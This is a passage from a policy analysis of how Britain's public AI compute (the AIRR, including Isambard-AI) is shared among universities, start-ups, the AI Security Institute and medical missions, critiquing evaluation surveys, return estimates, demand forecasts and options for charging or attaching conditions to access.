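| AI for Science | UK researchers in priority fields | 200,000 to 1,000,000 GPU-hours, 6 months | UKRI and DSIT, after expert review | Closed December 2025 |
| AI open access | UK researchers and AI developers in the same fields | 50,000 to 1,400,000 GPU-hours, 6 or 12 months | UKRI and BIST, after applicants review one another | Closed July 2026 |
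| Sovereign AI research call | Universities and public research organisations | No published size; short projects | Independent panel | Closed July 2025 |
| Sovereign AI start-up offer | UK start-ups | Up to 1,000,000 GPU-hours | Sovereign AI Unit | Closed |
| Cloud pilot | Small and medium-sized firms | Up to £400,000 in cloud credits | BIST | Closed July 2026 |

A university group that applies today can get at most 10,000 GPU-hours, or about 0.02% of Isambard-AI's annual capacity. It has to wait for another call to apply for a larger award. Between calls, the only openly available AIRR awards are the small ones that DSIT said it wanted to move away from.

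### Academics, companies and AISI

By late 2026, academics accounted for roughly three quarters of the AIRR's use and companies for about one quarter. Salmon notes that universities were also the heaviest users in the London Economics evaluation, with 414 projects at 43 institutions. Project counts can mislead, though, because one award of 1 million GPU-hours equals a hundred full Gateway awards. If all 414 university projects had been Gateway awards, they would have used at most 4.1 million GPU-hours, less than a tenth of what Isambard-AI can supply in a year.

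The government does not appear to have published AISI's share of computer time, either as a percentage or in GPU-hours. Outsiders cannot work it out by subtraction, because the Sovereign AI Unit's total is also unpublished. AISI may use a large part of Isambard-AI, or it may use very little and do most of its testing on other machines. There may be good reasons to keep individual tests secret, but an annual total would reveal little about them.

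In October 2026 Nvidia promised Britain computing power worth $250 million over five years for research on AI safety, but no published figure shows how much of it AISI will receive. Meese's *Nvidia donerer regnekraft til KI-forskning i Storbritannia* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told Reuters the resources would go to safety testing of AI agents and to helping British researchers build stronger safeguards. It mentions AISI as part of Britain's ambition to lead in this field but gives no amount for it. The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety* (2026) describes the recipients as academic laboratories. Counting the $250 million as an addition to AISI's own compute would therefore be a mistake.

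At an assumed rental price of $2.50 per GPU-hour, Nvidia's gift of $50 million a year would provide 20 million GPU-hours. That is about two fifths of Isambard-AI's annual supply and more than the two large open calls offered together. *NVIDIA donates $250 million to AI safety research in UK* (Carrillo, 2026) reports that researchers will get access to the compute through Nvidia's cloud partners in Britain. In Clifford's terms, this compute is domestic rather than sovereign unless British officials decide who uses it.

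## The first results and the competing claims

In November 2026 the government published its first evaluation of the AIRR. London Economics had won the £265,224 contract, according to BidStats' *Monitoring and Evaluation of the AI Research Resource*. The firm was to assess whether the programme had improved access to compute, and whether this was leading to more science, a skilled workforce, wider use of AI and safer AI.

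The evaluators counted projects and surveyed users. Salmon reports that the vast majority of users thought the benefits were worth the time and resources needed to get access. Around two fifths said access had led to innovations, products or services. The evaluators also found that staff had gained skills from running the machines, and that universities and companies were finding it easier to work together. Salmon mentions no finding on safer AI.

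Two fifths is high for such a young service. The evaluators cited a supercomputer ranking from November 2025, so they were probably describing the first months after the July launch. Few research projects develop a product that quickly, and "innovation" can mean anything from a new drug candidate to useful software.

A survey of users also lacks a comparison group. Everyone who answers has received free computing time and may want more. Groups that UKRI turned down may have found chips elsewhere and produced just as many innovations, but only a survey that included them could show this.

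The AI for Science lottery may already offer UKRI a better test. If UKRI did draw lots, the winners and losers differed only by luck, and comparing their results two years later would give a fair estimate of what the computing time added. Any ballot for the cloud credits would allow the same comparison among small firms. For either comparison, officials would have to keep in touch with the unsuccessful applicants.

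A survey from May 2026 comes closer to asking what users would have done without the AIRR. Olson (2026), in *Why Did Britain Spend $300 Million on a Single Computer?*, reports that 87% of Isambard-AI's users were doing work they could not have done without free access. She does not say how many people answered. Some had already given much the same answer, because the UK government chose projects for its 2025 research call partly on whether they would be impossible without Isambard-AI.

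Even with those allowances, 87% is hard to dismiss in a country that had fewer than a thousand suitable public chips in 2023. But the figure measures how much users depend on the machine, not whether their work was worth doing, since a pointless project that needs 500 chips would also have been impossible without it.

### Six pounds for every pound

A companion report on all of Britain's AI compute investments gives a central estimate of £6 returned for every £1 of public spending. Such estimates are usually made by valuing the research and business activity that the spending supports, then subtracting what would have happened anyway. The second step is mostly guesswork. If half of the benefits behind the £6 would have arrived without the public machines, and the model had not allowed for this, the true return would be £3.

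London Economics' *The scientific and economic impacts of ARCHER2, the UK's national supercomputer* (2026) puts the return on the Edinburgh machine at £8.30 per £1, with £4.2 billion in benefits over five years. If ministers relied on the two ratios alone, they would buy more machines like ARCHER2, which is little help for AI and which UKRI chose to close. The gap between £6 and £8.30 may well come from the methods, and if so, neither number is much use for choosing between investments.

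Ministers now expect AI to add £120 billion by 2030, after the government recently had to abandon a modelled estimate of £400 billion from a report that Google had commissioned (Stan, 2026, *UK AI growth figure of £400bn came from a Google report*).

Even if the £6 figure is correct, it is an average across all users. To divide up the computing time, officials need to know what each claimant would achieve with the next million GPU-hours, which an average doesn't show.

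### A demand forecast that does not add up

According to Salmon, the consultancy Technopolis estimated in a study for the government that Britain now needs 33 to 40 billion GPU-hours a year, measured in hours on Nvidia's H100 chip, and will need 1.1 trillion by 2031. By the study's figures, national programmes meet about 15% of current demand for advanced compute.

These numbers are hard to reconcile. A chip running continuously supplies 8,760 GPU-hours a year, so 33 to 40 billion GPU-hours would occupy 3.8 to 4.6 million H100s. Epoch AI estimated the world's installed AI computing power at a little over 15 million H100s. Britain, with about 3% of the world's economic output, would need at least a quarter of that total.

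The 15% is even harder to believe as a share of GPU-hours. Meeting that share of the estimated demand would take between 565,000 and 685,000 chips running continuously. The UK government lists 6,472 in Isambard-AI and Dawn, enough for about 57 million GPU-hours a year, or roughly 0.15% of the demand. No other British public machine is nearly large enough to explain the hundredfold difference.

The most likely explanation is that the 15% comes from survey answers and does not refer to hours, though this is an inference. In a tally of answers, a doctoral student with a small award can count as much as a company with 10,000 chips. Technopolis and London Economics' *UK High-Performance Computing for AI* was a questionnaire about current use, expected growth and barriers to access. In its *Call for input*, the trade body techUK invited responses from anyone who used such computing or expected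 to, so respondents selected themselves. Technopolis acknowledges that users of national facilities were probably over-represented.

Technopolis's forecast for 2031 has a similar problem. Supplying 1.1 trillion GPU-hours would take about 126 million H100s, which at 700 watts each would draw 88 gigawatts. The evidence DSIT (2025) published with the Compute Roadmap uses a McKinsey forecast in which British AI computing draws 13.6 gigawatts by 2035 if demand is high. Newer chips do more work per watt, but they would have to be more than six times as efficient as the H100 to meet Technopolis's 2031 demand with the power McKinsey forecasts for 2035.

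The growth rate may be more reliable than the totals, since a mistake in the units would affect both years equally. Technopolis expects demand to grow about thirtyfold in five years, which means doubling every year. The AIRR's planned expansion would multiply its capacity by 1.8 a year, so the public machines would fall slightly further behind demand even if the whole plan were delivered on time.

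The use of existing machines provides better evidence of scarcity. Olson reports that Isambard-AI runs at more than 90% of capacity and that, for some projects, applicants have asked for ten times the computing time available. Her account relies partly on the Bristol team, which wants money for a larger machine across the road. But DSIT had described a similar shortage before the AIRR opened, when UKRI's AI cluster was oversubscribed by 350%. London Economics found, though, that the AIRR itself had enough capacity in its early months.

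A House of Lords committee is examining whether Britain's main problem is too little computing infrastructure or poor access to what it has. According to Business Quarter's *Lords examine UK's AI computing capacity* (2026), the inquiry also covers how public machines should complement commercial services. The committee will accept written evidence until 15 January 2027.

### Safety testing as a public good

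AISI has the clearest economic argument for a share. If one company pays to discover a dangerous ability in an AI model, its competitors benefit from the warning without paying. Companies therefore have too little reason to do this work, and a developer testing its own product may prefer a reassuring answer. Markets tend to provide too little of what economists call public goods, which nobody can easily be stopped from using and which one person can use without leaving less for others. Published safety findings fit this description well. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, for instance, makes the results of two years of testing available to governments, companies and the public.

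This is a strong argument for funding safety tests, but a weaker one for reserving part of Isambard-AI. Companies such as Anthropic do not release their best models' parameters, so AISI will often have to test those models on the companies' servers. It has more use for public chips when it studies openly available models or develops new safeguards. The most sensitive tests may need a more secure computer than one shared by hundreds of university and company projects.

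AISI could keep those tests on separate machines and use the AIRR for the rest. But outsiders cannot judge how much it needs, because the government does not publish AISI's share. Its demand probably comes in bursts, for example before a developer releases a new model. In that case, priority in the queue would suit AISI better than a fixed block of chips.

### What universities can do with a small award

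University researchers can argue that they have few alternatives and that their results usually become public. National facilities provide just under a third of the advanced compute that academics use, according to the Technopolis study, while companies rely heavily on commercial clouds.

DSIT gives a good example of what happens when academics have too few chips. Researchers at University College London and Moorfields Eye Hospital trained RETFound, a model that detects disease in images of the retina, on 1.6 million scans. They had 8 to 16 A100 chips for a month, so they shrank each image from 1,000 by 1,000 pixels to 128 by 128, which discarded about 98% of the pixels.

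DSIT uses the case to argue for more compute, but it is also relevant to the complaint that the AIRR spreads its time too thinly. RETFound took between 5,800 and 11,700 GPU-hours, close to the 10,000 in a Gateway award, and Isambard-AI's chips are faster than A100s. A small award can evidently support important research, but it would not have been enough to use the full images. If computation grew in proportion to the number of pixels, the team would have needed about 350,000 to 700,000 GPU-hours, which only the large calls or a start-up award could provide.

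So universities need both small and large awards, and there is no obvious reason to treat 414 projects as a sign of waste. Spreading computing time too thinly is a more serious concern for groups that succeed with a small award and then have to wait for the next large call.

Technopolis also argues for breadth. It used five years of data from OpenAlex, a catalogue of research papers, and found that academics' interest in AI had grown fastest in the arts and humanities, by more than 200%. It concluded that future demand would be "distributed, not concentrated in a small number of domains". The growth figures may exaggerate the need for computing time, because a field that starts from almost nothing can triple easily, and historians do not need a supercomputer to write about AI or to transcribe letters with a chatbot.

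### Cosine and the case for start-ups

Cosine is training its model for regulated industries partly on British data. Olson reports that Cosine plans to offer the model to banks, phone companies and weapons manufacturers in early 2027. A bank could run the model and keep sensitive data on its own servers, and could switch to it if an American supplier withdrew. Several British finance and defence firms are helping to choose the tasks and security standards.

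The model does not have to match the best American ones. Simon McIntosh-Smith, who runs the Bristol centre, told Olson that "you can still build something that's good enough", and such a model may be enough for a bank that wants summaries of its internal reports. If Cosine succeeds, Britain also gains a growing company and its employees' skills.

But a British bank can already download a capable Chinese model for free. Olson answers that the bank gets a say in what a domestic model learns to do. That advantage is smaller than protection from a sudden loss of access, which the Chinese model also offers, since nobody abroad can switch it off once it is on the bank's servers. The stronger reasons to prefer Cosine are that a bank may not trust a Chinese model with sensitive work and that it can hold a British supplier to a contract.

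The other difficulty is who profits from publicly funded computing. *Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025), a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British body that studies the social effects of AI, uses the term "value capture" to mean that the public pays for the computing and private owners take most of the gain. On the earlier estimate, a million GPU-hours costs the public about £1.4 million.

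The Sovereign AI Unit's right of first refusal on future investments only partly addresses this, because the government would normally pay the same price as other investors. If the computing time it provided has made a company more valuable, the government pays for that increase a second time. Taking a small stake in return for the computing time would be fairer to taxpayers, although founders might then prefer to rent chips commercially.

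### Cancer vaccines and the choice of missions

Oxford researchers are using Isambard-AI to train AI to help create personalised cancer vaccines. These vaccines train a patient's immune system to attack the mutations in that patient's tumour, and a model may help scientists predict which mutations make good targets. Another group, at Imperial College London, is using National Health Service data to develop a model that could detect Alzheimer's disease from an early blood test.

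The possible benefits are far larger than the cost of the computing time, so even a small chance of success could justify a generous award. But even with a better model, doctors still have to test each vaccine in patients, which takes years, and computing may not be what delays the work.

The long wait also means that counting new products after a few months will favour a software start-up and make cancer research look unproductive. If ministers favour the projects that report results soonest, they will tend to give too little computing time to the missions they say matter most.

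Officials who favour national missions have to decide which fields count, and they may choose badly or follow political fashion. They have so far limited this risk by choosing broad fields and leaving the scoring to reviewers. They can also change the list of fields with each call. Any method of allocating scarce chips favours some applicants, but publishing the priorities at least lets critics challenge them.

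Missions and universities compete for computing time less than their separate labels suggest. The Oxford and Imperial projects are academic research and count towards the three quarters of use that goes to academics. When officials give more time to medical missions, most of it may move from one university department to another. Giving more time to start-ups or AISI would take more from universities.

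### Charging for time

Charging for computing time would discourage people from asking for far more than they need, bring in money and show which users value the time most. Olson asked McIntosh-Smith why his team does not charge when demand is so high, and he replied that charging would displace some socially valuable projects.

He is right about universities. Most academics would pay from public grants, so the government would be charging itself, and the computing time would go to the groups with the largest grants. A price works well when what people will pay is a reasonable guide to what something is worth, but the value of a cancer vaccine or a safety test goes mostly to people who are not bidding.

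His answer is less convincing for companies, which expect to sell what they make. They use about a quarter of Isambard-AI's time, or nearly 11 million GPU-hours a year at 90% use. Charging them the full cost of £1.40 per GPU-hour would raise about £15 million a year if they all stayed, though some would leave. The sum is small beside a £1 billion expansion, but every firm that left would free computing time for someone with no alternative. Companies in the 2026 open access call already had to put their own money into their projects, so officials would need to allow for that when setting a price.

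A lower rate for firms with little revenue, rising once they have raised private money, would avoid shutting out the youngest ones.

### Conditions on access

Davies and Vipra propose that governments explore conditions instead. Users might have to publish their findings, share their trained models and meet standards for safety testing, while keeping the right to develop commercial products. The Ada report warns that strict terms could deter valuable research, and concedes that specific mechanisms "remain underdeveloped".

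Academics could meet such conditions fairly easily, because many publish their work anyway. Models trained on patient records would need an exception, because they can sometimes reveal details of those records. Imperial's Alzheimer's team could publish its methods and accuracy without releasing the model.

The same rule could destroy Cosine's business. If the company had to give away its model, a bank could run it without paying, and private investors would have less reason to fund the next version. Delaying the release, perhaps until two years after launch, might preserve most of the commercial value and still give the public something back.

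Public First's *Capability, control and growth* suggests rewarding openness in advance by giving British developers of open-source AI preferential access to compute. It describes the direct public cost as low because the AIRR already exists. But on a machine that is more than 90% busy, nearly every hour given to one group is taken from another. Preferential access may still be worthwhile, since many firms can build on an open model, but officials should weigh that benefit against the hours other groups lose.

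Davies and Vipra also recommend independent advisory bodies to help allocate public compute, with members from universities, civil society and smaller companies, and clear rules on conflicts of interest. In Britain, such a body could compare the four claims if the government told it how many GPU-hours each one uses.
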